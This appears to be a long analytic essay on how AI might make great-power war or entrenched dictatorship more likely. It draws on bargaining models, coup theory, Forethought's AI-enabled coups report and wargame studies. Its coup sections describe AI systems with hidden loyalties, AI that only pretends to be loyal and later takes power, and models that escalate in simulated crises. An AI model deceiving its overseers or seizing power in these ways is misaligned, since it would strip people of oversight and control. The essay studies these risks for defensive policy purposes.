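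Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and expects war to do it damage worth 10% of the prize. Each will then demand at least 60% of the prize, so no bargain can satisfy both. Comparing their evidence could bring their estimates closer, but revealing a military advantage may destroy it. If a government proves it can disable its rival's radar by revealing the software flaw it would exploit, the rival can try to fix the flaw. Cyber weapons are therefore an unusually clear case of the private information that Fearon described in 1995.

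Nuclear weapons reduce the danger from overconfidence. If war would do each side damage worth 0.6, the same two governments would each accept as little as 0.1 and could easily find a bargain. Fearon also suggests, in the Perry World House volume, that cyber weapons could make leaders more cautious. A general who can't be sure his own systems will work has less confidence in any complicated attack. The effect would be weaker if only one side had good reason to doubt its systems.

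AI could also give governments better information. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to errors caused by emotion. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, explains in the Perry World House volume why governments could verify at least some limits on AI. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres need so much money and electricity that they are hard to hide, so inspectors could estimate how much computing power a country has and ask it to account for most of its use.

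But outside observers who know where the chips are probably couldn't tell from visible signs alone whether they are being used for civilian or military work. Better algorithms also let a country get more from the same chips. Special hardware could record some facts about a model without revealing its secrets, but engineers would have to develop it and governments would have to agree to install it. Brundage notes that earlier arms control agreements took years to negotiate and carry out. Verification might therefore not be ready when governments need it most.

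ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* finds a different reason for optimism in how close the AI race is. It puts the American lead at about seven months, or a 2.7% difference in model performance, and argues that effective international rules probably require near-parity. It says the superpowers began to control nuclear weapons only after the Soviet Union had caught up.

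The nuclear comparison supports only part of this argument. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, yet both sides wanted to avoid war over Cuba. The ability to retaliate mattered more than having equal numbers of warheads. Near-parity in AI also reduces the risk of war only while it lasts. If a seven-month lead could suddenly grow, each government might see a last chance to win the race or to stop the other from winning.

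### Less time to stop a crisis

Military AI could start or widen a conflict before leaders have time to prevent it. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen with existing technology. In the first, armed forces let machines respond automatically to an attack. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft from two countries that met might then react to each other in ways neither government intended. In the second, people keep the final decision but rely too heavily on a system that predicts what the enemy will do.

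Psychologists call this second problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when there is reason to doubt it. Erskine and Miller think it is worse with language models because their fluent answers look like careful human judgement. More accurate systems could add to the problem, since officers may stop checking a machine that has often been right. Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises, but how a model behaves in a game is only indirect evidence of how a government would use one.

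Nuclear weapons are the most worrying case. The Soviet Union built a system, often called the "dead hand", that could partly automate a retaliatory launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that are losing ground might find such a system attractive again. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement is useful, but it doesn't cover the warning systems and intelligence reports that a human decision would depend on.

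Mueller argues that historical evidence strongly favours the view that wars don't start by accident. Leaders can usually still decide whether to continue after an unintended clash. But the record comes from a time when people had to carry out almost every step towards war, so it is less reassuring about forces that can fire without them. Uncrewed weapons could also make it easier to stop. If two drones destroy each other, nobody dies, and both governments can treat the incident as a malfunction. Automated weapons therefore seem more likely to increase the number of small clashes than to cause a great-power war directly. Those clashes are more dangerous during a crisis in which both sides already expect an attack.

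### Taiwan's chips

Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including those that American companies use to train AI. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

Chips turn a dispute over territory into a dispute over future power as well. Powell compares such cases to the Golan Heights, the strategic high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. A state might give up territory if the concessions would end there, but not if the territory would help its rival demand more. In his model, small gains in strength don't make bargaining fail for this reason. The territory must shift the chance of victory by at least 11 percentage points if war would destroy 10% of the prize, and by at least 50 points if war would destroy a third.

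China probably could not gain this much by capturing the factories. They depend on foreign equipment, software and skilled workers, and fighting or sabotage could disable them. China might still gain by denying chips to the United States. American export controls already limit China's access to the best chips, so China would now lose less if the factories stopped working. The controls may slow China's AI projects, but they also weaken one of its economic reasons to avoid war.

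Taiwan's chips may become less important. Brundage expects that China could make more of the world's computing hardware at home over time, and new factories outside Taiwan would make the United States less dependent on the island too. China also claimed Taiwan long before anyone trained AI. Chips are therefore more likely to be a contributing cause of a war over Taiwan than a necessary one.

Fearon's defence of nuclear deterrence is least reassuring about Taiwan, because China and the United States could fight over the island without either trying to conquer the other. He lists Taiwan among the issues that could lead nuclear powers to accept a high risk of war. He also thinks better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. But he expects AI to favour defenders generally, because attacking troops have to expose themselves when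 they cross open ground or water. An invasion of Taiwan could therefore become harder if both sides had similar systems.

### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

A great-power war may begin as a smaller war that draws great powers in. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how AI could make this more likely. Its first model multiplies four quantities: the number of smaller wars, the share in which great powers become involved on opposing sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the chance that attempts to calm the situation fail.

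They give no numerical estimate, but an invented example shows how the model works. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars a year, great powers take opposing sides in 10% of them, 2% of those come close to direct fighting, and diplomacy fails in 10% of these crises. That gives an expected 0.012 great-power wars a year, or about one every 83 years. If AI raised diplomacy's failure rate to 20% and nothing else changed, the expected number would double.

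AI could have this effect by leaving less time for diplomacy or by filling a crisis with convincing false reports. Kempkey and colleagues also expect smaller wars to serve as testing grounds for military AI, which could speed up an arms race. In another model, they consider how many smaller wars together affect relations between great powers, including the trust lost when those powers back opposite sides. They cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946.

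They say that smaller wars never escalated to great-power war during the Cold War, and credit careful management, including direct communication between the superpowers and leaders having hours to make decisions. The claim that none escalated is true only if the Korean War doesn't count as a great-power war. It began as a war between the two Koreas and then drew in American and Chinese troops, so if it counts, the only great-power war since 1945 escalated from a smaller war.

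Korea makes this route more credible than the limited attention it gets in the literature on AI would suggest, but it doesn't show how much AI would add to the risk. Kempkey and colleagues stress that they judge the direction of each effect, not its size, and several effects could go the other way. Drones let a great power help its ally without risking soldiers' lives, and better monitoring could help both sides recognise a false report. It is reasonable to think that AI raises the risk somewhat, but the evidence doesn't yet support an estimate of how much.

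### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed preventing a dangerous AI race through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Each state would know this and so would not try.

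Debs and Monteiro's theory offers the proposal some support, since a credible threat to stop a visible project can deter a government from starting it. But rivals would have to see the project clearly, agree on what was forbidden and be able to stop it without unacceptable harm to themselves. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. According to the essay, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, intelligence about the other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

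The lack of a clear threshold for acting against a rival's AI project is especially serious. AI improves through many training runs and software changes that may each look ordinary, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. A government may act too late if it waits for certainty, but may attack a harmless commercial project if it acts early. The threat of attack could also lead governments to hide their work or spread it across more sites, making the next project harder to judge.

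Brundage suggests a safer way to use threats. Governments would first agree on safety standards and ways to check compliance. A country that broke the rules would face a series of penalties known in advance, such as losing access to chips, with military action reserved for extreme cases. This would give leaders clearer warnings and more chances to step back, but it depends on an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

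Minor sabotage is much more plausible than the full MAIM strategy. A cyberattack that ruined a training run might cause no deaths and would not count as a great-power war. It could delay a rival and so reduce the pressure for a larger attack, or it could set off reprisals. MAIM looks weak as a general guarantee of peace because its strongest threat, an attack on a nuclear power's territory, could start the war it is meant to prevent.

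### Can the United States promise restraint?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could instead reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This addresses the commitment problem directly, but the promise is hard to believe if the country making it may soon be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking it.

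The paper examines several ways a government could make its promise more believable. Public promises put a government's reputation at risk, but a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Spending money to show good intentions works no better, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid a preventive attack. It has even more to gain from reaching dominance unharmed. The government could place valuable assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise, but the assets might be worth little compared with control of the world. Its leaders could also change their minds, or lose an election to someone who had never supported the promise.

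A technical guarantee would be stronger. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or build hardware that keeps those systems from gaining certain abilities. However, nobody can yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that known systems had these limits and that nobody had a secret system without them. Even then, an AI system that was safe in itself might help scientists invent a dangerous weapon.

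Reassurance may not have to be perfect to prevent war. Suppose the state in the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, will keep the same chances unless AI gives the United States total dominance. The state thinks there is a 50% chance that such dominance is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to take everything. The combined risk is 12.5%. Attacking is worth 5 and waiting is worth up to 4.94, so the state slightly prefers war. If US restraint halves the last probability, the combined risk falls to about 6% and waiting is worth up to 5.22, so the state can do better by waiting.

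The numbers are invented, but they support Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is most useful when rivals are uncertain. It would be far less useful with a government that was sure it would soon lose its independence. Restraint also doesn't have to last forever if the weaker side expects to catch up. The measures would work best if adopted together and early, while rivals still had enough power to punish a broken promise.

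Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state can sometimes benefit from giving up part of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. In the nineteenth century, states that gained territory sometimes compensated their rivals with territory elsewhere. The United States could do something similar by sharing access to advanced AI or slowing its own progress, but a government that believed it was in a race would find either hard to accept.

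A threatened state can also reduce its own reasons to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever develops AGI first. In Fearon's model, these measures raise *q*. A government that expects its submarines, power grid and communications to survive an attack by a more advanced rival has less to fear from falling behind and less reason to fight early.

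## Why AI could entrench authoritarian rule, and why it might not

A dictator needs soldiers who obey him, officials who carry out his decisions, workers whose output he can tax, and powerful allies who choose not to overthrow him. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, but AI could make authoritarian rule more secure by doing their work. The size of the danger depends on how much the need for other people has restrained rulers, and on how fully machines could remove that need.

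### Allies and crowds

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, separates the problem of controlling the population from the problem of sharing power with allies. Romania in 1989 is an example of failed control. Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere, and the crowd demanded that he resign. He ordered his security forces to disperse the crowd, but the protests spread and the army refused to keep using force. He was under arrest within three days, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary military trial.

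Allies overthrow dictators far more often than crowds do. No court can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to replace him. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that parties and legislatures help dictatorships survive by making it easier to share power, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

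A few rulers, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, escape this threat by gradually taking power from their allies until nobody close to them can resist. They usually lose office for some other reason. Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi, and foreign troops removed Saddam Hussein. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) observe that no dictator is inherently secure. AI could let many more rulers become established autocrats if it did the work they now need allies to do.

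### The price of loyalty

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) attributes how leaders govern to the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. If the winning coalition is large, as in a democracy, the leader does best by providing public goods such as safety and clean water. If it is small, paying its members directly is cheaper.

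In this account, known as selectorate theory, supporters are also more loyal when *W* is small compared with *S*. A challenger can promise them a large reward for changing sides, but once in power he will choose the coalition he likes best, and each of them has only a *W*/*S* chance of belonging to it. In a simplified version of the model, where leaders offer only money, the ruler has to spend at least this share of the state's revenue on his coalition:

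(1 − *d*)/(1 − *dW*/*S*)

As in Fearon's model of war, *d* is the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If *d* is 0.9, a ruler who needs the support of half the selectorate must spend about 18% of revenue on his supporters. A ruler who needs only 1% must spend 10%, and can do as he likes with the rest.

AI could shrink the winning coalition (*W*) by replacing soldiers and officials. That would not always make loyalty cheaper, because the selectorate (*S*) might shrink too. If a ruler replaces his whole army with machines that five engineers control, and he needs three of them on his side, *W*/*S* is 60% and he has to spend about 22% of revenue to keep those three loyal. He is safe from a mutiny by soldiers but depends heavily on a few people who could switch his army off.

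The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appeared. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, rechecked the main tests from a 2003 book by Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues. The book's method had the same effect as leaving democracy out of the analysis, so it attributed the effects of other features of democracies to *W*. After Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they examined lost statistical significance or changed direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high. The theory is still useful for working out a ruler's incentives, but we can't use it to estimate how much a smaller coalition would change a government's behaviour.

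### Why elites gave away the vote

People outside the selectorate can still revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

Their answer is that elites feared revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop once the danger passed. This is a commitment problem, like the one that can cause preventive war. The vote solved it by giving the poor the power to set taxes in later years.

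Suppose a poor person earns 50 a year, would get 62.5 after a revolution that destroyed half of the country's wealth, and would get 70 in a democracy. If revolt is possible in only one year out of five, and the elite makes payments only in those years, the poor person's average income rises to about 56, with later years counted for less. That isn't enough to prevent a revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote. If revolt is possible in four years out of five, the payments raise the average to about 66, and the elite can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

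If automated police make revolt hopeless every year, the elite in this model no longer has a reason to offer votes or money, and the poor person stays at 50.

Other explanations for the spread of the vote don't depend on fear of revolution. Elites may have come to believe in equality, competing factions may have wanted new voters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three contributed but consider the threat of revolution the main reason in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. If values and party competition also mattered, democracy could outlast the threat of revolt, though it would be less secure.

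The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops this assumption. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a motive for a coup, especially in very unequal societies. AI would therefore be especially dangerous to democracy if it both increased inequality and made coups easier.

### Replacing people who might refuse

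Obedient machines could make it much easier for a leader to seize power. Suppose he needs ten military units, each has an 80% chance of complying, and a single refusal would stop him. If the units decide independently, his chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, only two can refuse, and his chance rises to 0.8^2, or 64%.

The change is more dramatic where soldiers are loyal to the constitution. If each unit has only a 10% chance of complying, the leader's chance rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred.

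But soldiers don't decide independently. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that the outcome of a military coup depends on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Most want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who believe the announcement can join them and make the coup succeed. Tom Davidson, who researches AI and coups, says he finds this account persuasive in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

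Shared expectations make the units' decisions similar, which greatly reduces the effect of automation in the example. Suppose the coup is equally likely to look like succeeding or failing, and each unit complies with a probability of 0.98 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. The average is still 0.8, but the leader now succeeds 41% of the time with ten human units and 67% of the time with two. If the human units always made the same choice, his chance would be 80% however many he replaced, as long as at least one remained.

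Davidson thinks 10% of the forces could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. An AI system that stops as a safety measure when its orders are unclear might therefore make a coup easier, because it wouldn't oppose the plotters.

Machines that share the same software would also tend to obey or refuse together. Suppose all eight machines run on one model with a 95% chance of refusing an illegal order. The leader's chance of success is then 5% of 64%, or about 3%, which is lower than with ten human units. So how developers design military AI could matter more than how many soldiers it replaces.

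### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could let a few people seize a state, including an established democracy. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. AI systems in 2025 were far from having these abilities. The argument has three parts.

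AI systems could be openly loyal to the people who hold office. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military robots to follow his orders, and during an international crisis the army may buy them before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders. Davidson says in the interview that under current American law it might be entirely legal to program such robots to follow the president. Civilian officials can now delay an improper order, refuse it or tell a journalist, and a president who replaced them with loyal software would remove that check. Cheap AI labour would also let him enforce laws selectively against his opponents, which governments often lack the staff to do.

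An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for one person. Forethought thinks the heads of leading AI companies are most likely to benefit, because they have the most control over how their companies build these systems. In 2025, such deception was still basic and easy to detect. Whether it stays easy to detect depends on whether detection methods keep up with the systems and how much access outside auditors get.

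A few people could also have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, governments may merge projects for security, and a company that automates its own research may pull far ahead. Within a project, executives or senior officials might use systems they consider too dangerous to release. They could plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone trying to stop them. Many groups with similar systems could keep one another in check.

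Openly or secretly loyal AI systems are dangerous only if governments or armies use them widely, but exclusive access to AI is dangerous even without wide use. These advantages also reinforce one another. For example, a leader with the best AI adviser could more easily persuade the army to adopt systems that obey him.

Of the routes to power that Forethought describes, a takeover by an elected leader seems the most plausible in a rich democracy. Such takeovers already happen more often than military coups and need less automation. Their outcome is often uncertain for years. Davidson notes that in Venezuela the future ruler spent time in prison before voters elected him. A leader wouldn't need armed robots until the end of such a contest, but AI could help him at every stage by giving him better advice than his opponents have.

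The scenarios in which one person secretly builds an army or takes over a country's military robots require several much larger advances in AI at once. They are also harder to judge from history, because nobody has ever seized a modern state without human supporters. That record gives little reason to expect such a coup, but it can't rule one out if AI removes the need for supporters.

A coup can also fail after the plotters have taken the capital. Davidson describes a case in Ghana where the soldiers in power faced such widespread discontent that they returned the country to a more democratic government. They needed the rest of society to cooperate to keep the country running. Plotters who could replace striking workers and officials with machines would have less reason to give in.

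### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could lose power without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that needed mass armies had to bargain with soldiers, and those that wanted educated workers built schools. Even autocrats invested in education, which helped prepare South Korea and Taiwan for democracy two generations later. If AI did most of the work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens, even if no law changed and elections continued.

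If citizens' work provided 80% of a government's revenue and AI companies provided 20%, a strike by half the workforce would cost the government 40% of its income. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it 10%. Citizens might not see this loss of leverage coming. In a simple economic simulation that *Gradual Disempowerment* adapts, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI can do every job.

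Oil-rich states are the closest existing comparison, because their governments can also raise money without much help from their citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, studied how governments respond when protests and other unrest increase. Where the ruling coalition was smallest, extra oil revenue or foreign aid worth 10% of national income was followed five years later by a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in an index that includes civil liberties and media access. Where the coalition was large, the money had no significant effect on the index. The pattern was similar when they used an ordinary measure of democracy instead of coalition size, so Clarke and Stone's criticism of the earlier work does little to weaken this finding.

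These results suggest that income from AI would strengthen existing autocracies more than it would weaken established democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Few retired people work, but they have great political influence in many democracies, which shows that votes can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need.

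The comparison is less reassuring about full automation, because Norway still needs its citizens to run hospitals, police the streets and defend the country. Retired people also live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has governed a population whose work had almost no economic value, so we can't tell whether elections would be enough. 80,000 Hours adds that elections might come too rarely to influence very fast changes, and that people might find it harder to understand what was happening if a few companies controlled the AI systems they relied on for information.

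This gradual loss of influence seems more likely to begin than an AI-enabled coup, because it needs no plot or obedient army. Businesses and governments would cause it by saving money. It would also leave more time to respond, for example by giving citizens shares in AI companies while they could still insist on it. But people may feel no need to act while their incomes are rising.

### Better surveillance in existing autocracies

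Even simple AI can help a government that is already authoritarian. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that they can enable authoritarian practices without being advanced or even accurate. Common problems include central databases that combine many kinds of personal information, shared use by civilian agencies and the military, and weak oversight. These problems also occur in democracies, so a future autocrat might inherit much of what is needed for authoritarian rule.

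Surveillance of ordinary citizens protects a dictator against only some of the threats to his rule. Popular uprisings and public pressure to democratise account for 62 of the 303 exits in Svolik's data. Preventing half of them would have cut the total by 10%, whereas preventing half of the 205 removals by insiders would have cut it by 34%. The two dangers aren't fully separate, since officers sometimes turn against a ruler because crowds are in the streets, but using AI to monitor generals and ministers would probably still protect a dictator more than using it to monitor ordinary citizens.

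But someone has to run the surveillance. A security chief who can read every minister's messages knows who is unhappy and can hide his own plans, so he may be more dangerous to the ruler than the plotters he is supposed to catch. The ruler can give rival agencies separate systems, but then each agency sees less. Surveillance alone therefore can't stop a ruler from depending on his allies, though it may help him choose which ones to trust.

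### What dictators don't know

Fear keeps people from telling a dictator the truth. The more he represses people, the less he knows about how many really support him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). In Romania, for example, Ceaușescu himself called the rally that began his fall. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests and the state took grain based on those figures, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions.

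AI could help autocrats learn what officials and citizens hide from them. With satellite images, a government can estimate how much grain is in the fields without asking local officials, and software can find patterns in messages that people thought were private. But people censor themselves when they know the state is watching, and a system trained on what they write may learn only what they think is safe to say. *Spirals of Delusion* (Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could in this way reinforce an autocrat's mistaken beliefs.

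Rare threats are also hard to detect. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of ten million are plotting against the government, and a system correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 plotters and 99,900 innocent people, so only about 9% of those it flags will be guilty. A ruthless government might arrest them all. But if loyal citizens are often punished too, loyalty protects them less and they have more reason to resist.

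Bad information seems more likely to cause disastrous policies than to bring down a regime quickly. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, survived the Great Leap Forward famine. The problem is more serious for a ruler who wants his regime to last for centuries, because he has to avoid fatal mistakes throughout.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives another reason why AI might make authoritarian states less secure. Rulers control people by threatening to punish them, but an AI system does not fear prison, so it could prove disloyal in ways that threats can't correct. Rulers would also face many citizens who had lost their jobs and had reason to be angry.

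Unreliable AI is a real danger to a dictator, but AI's lack of fear also has advantages for him. Plotters can't frighten or bribe a machine in the usual ways, and it won't refuse to fire on protesters because it has family among them. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed even with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the AI might later take power from the people who staged it. Neither outcome would make the public freer. Unemployed citizens threaten a dictator only if they can still revolt, and loyal automated forces would make that much harder.

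### Rival systems and slow armies

Opposition parties, courts and journalists would have AI too. It could help them find illegal orders in thousands of documents or organise a campaign with few staff. A leader would gain little from AI advice if his opponents had equally good advice. 80,000 Hours thinks strong competition between AI companies could keep capable systems spread among many groups, and that AI could make governments more transparent.

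Equal access to AI helps most while the struggle is over votes, laws and public opinion, and much less once one side controls the armed forces. A court with excellent AI can quickly explain why a president's order is illegal, but it still needs somebody to enforce the ruling. The best protection is therefore to make sure control of force is divided before a crisis begins.

Armies will also take time to automate. They test weapons for years, and robots need people to repair, refuel and rearm them. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious but thinks competition with other countries could overcome that caution. But coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. In the earlier example with independent units, replacing four of the ten would raise the leader's chance from 11% to 26%. Slow automation postpones the danger and gives legislatures time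 to set rules, but even a partly automated army may be dangerous.

### Machines that obey the law

If developers can make AI obey a ruler, they may also be able to make it obey the law. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, spreading control of military AI systems among several people, and buying them from more than one company. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties. A leader could try to remove these protections, but that would alert others to his plans.

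Law-following AI would work best against an obvious crime, such as soldiers attacking parliament. It would be less useful in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim that the law is on their side. Someone would have to decide in advance whose interpretation the AI should follow. Developers can't avoid the question by telling the AI to do nothing in such a crisis, because a minority of forces loyal to one side may then be enough for that side to prevail.

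Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy mostly by legal means. Viktor Orbán's party used the parliamentary majority it had won to change Hungary's constitution. An AI system that followed every valid law would have helped the party carry out the changes. In an existing dictatorship, the law may require censorship and the arrest of dissidents, so law-following AI would make repression more efficient.

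Such systems could still greatly reduce the risk of a sudden coup in a democracy, but only if they work reliably under pressure and armies accept weapons that sometimes refuse a commander's order. Forethought notes that the military AI of 2025 followed instructions and left legal judgement to human operators. This protects democracy only as long as there are enough operators who might refuse an order.

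### What lock-in would require

To lock in their rule after a takeover, the new rulers would still have to stay united, survive changes of leader, keep foreign rivals from overthrowing them and correct their own mistakes.

Even if AI ended the threat of coups, uprisings and public pressure to democratise, a single-party regime would, by a rough calculation, still have about a 0.5% chance of ending each year. Those threats account for 88% of the exits in Svolik's data, and assassination and foreign intervention account for the other 12%. A single-party regime typically has a 4% annual risk of ending, and 12% of that is about 0.5%. At that rate, the regime would have a 62% chance of lasting a century. If it also had to replace its ruler three times, with a 92% chance of surviving each succession, its chance would fall to 48%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years, with a new ruler every 25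 years, would be about one in 3,000.

These figures mix data about leaders with data about regimes, so they are only illustrative. They do show that lock-in requires much more than a strong police force, because an annual risk that hardly matters within a dictator's lifetime would almost certainly end his regime within a thousand years.

Succession is difficult because supporters stay loyal partly for future rewards, which a dying ruler can't provide. Loyal machines would reduce this problem because they don't need rewards. But somebody must inherit the right to command them, and two heirs with equal claims could divide an automated army as easily as a human one. Medicine might delay succession by letting a ruler live much longer, but he could still die in an accident.

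A ruler might instead leave AI systems in charge of carrying out his wishes. Forethought thinks a regime could last indefinitely this way. The systems would have to keep the same goals through every repair and upgrade. If his heirs could change those goals, they might end the regime he wanted. But if nobody could change them, a mistake in the original instructions might be permanent. He would also be trusting the systems with all his power when he could no longer check how they used it.

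Foreign rivals are another obstacle, because the regime would have to conquer them, deter them or persuade them to leave it alone. Forethought argues that a coup in the country leading in AI, which it takes to be the United States for now, could eventually give the plotters control of the rest of the world. That depends on the country gaining an overwhelming lead. If nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, as Fearon expects, other nuclear powers could stay independent. But deterrence would also protect the new dictatorship from invasion, so it would make world control less likely without making the dictator easier to remove at home.

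Several locked-in dictatorships could also exist side by side. Each would have to keep up with the others' technology, and a ruler who stopped all change to protect himself might fall behind. Rivals could shelter exiles, spread information or sabotage the machines that kept him in power. A regime without rivals would avoid these dangers, but it would have to control the whole world, which no regime has ever done.

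## Experiments on escalation, obedience and persuasion

The arguments about war and dictatorship depend partly on how AI systems behave. AI advisers would make war more likely if they tended to recommend escalation. AI would make it easier to seize or keep power if it carried out orders that people would refuse, or if it persuaded voters better than human campaigners. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly with language models, the systems behind chatbots.

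### Wargames with and without people

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. The study compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and one model ran all eight countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in some way, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

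The study had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained. Rivera and colleagues also gave some countries the aim of changing the world order, which made conflict more likely from the start. They warn that their prompts probably affected the results.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The experts played in 48 teams as advisers to the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first decided how an American carrier group should respond to many Chinese militia boats, and whether it should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams chose what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 teams in the same crisis.

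GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The more advanced models were less like the experts, but they weren't consistently more aggressive. They were more likely than the experts to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon, but also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Even among the human teams that began by de-escalating, 65% chose aggressive actions after the misfire, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

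The models' responses to instructions were harder to predict. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Yet no model behaved significantly differently when the researchers described all the players as strict pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the researchers told them to. A leader who used such a model to test a plan would miss the objections that real advisers might raise.

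### What makes a model favour intervention

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested which facts make a model more willing to use force. He asked GPT-4o-mini to play a national leader and rate its willingness to order a military intervention from 0 to 100. The five scenarios included one resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine and one resembling a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In each scenario he varied seven facts, such as the expected number of deaths, between a high and a low value. This produced 640 versions, and he ran each one 100 times.

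The average score was 35. Strong public support at home raised it by 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 23. Military deaths, civilian deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by 6 to 9 points, with civilian deaths having the smallest effect.

The most relevant factor for preventive war is whether the opportunity to attack is about to disappear. A closing opportunity added only about one point to GPT-4o-mini's score, but it added 19 points to Claude Sonnet 3.5's when Chupilkin repeated the Ukraine-like scenario with four other models. A high chance of victory made Claude Sonnet 3.5 less willing to invade, which is hard to explain. Average scores in this scenario ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

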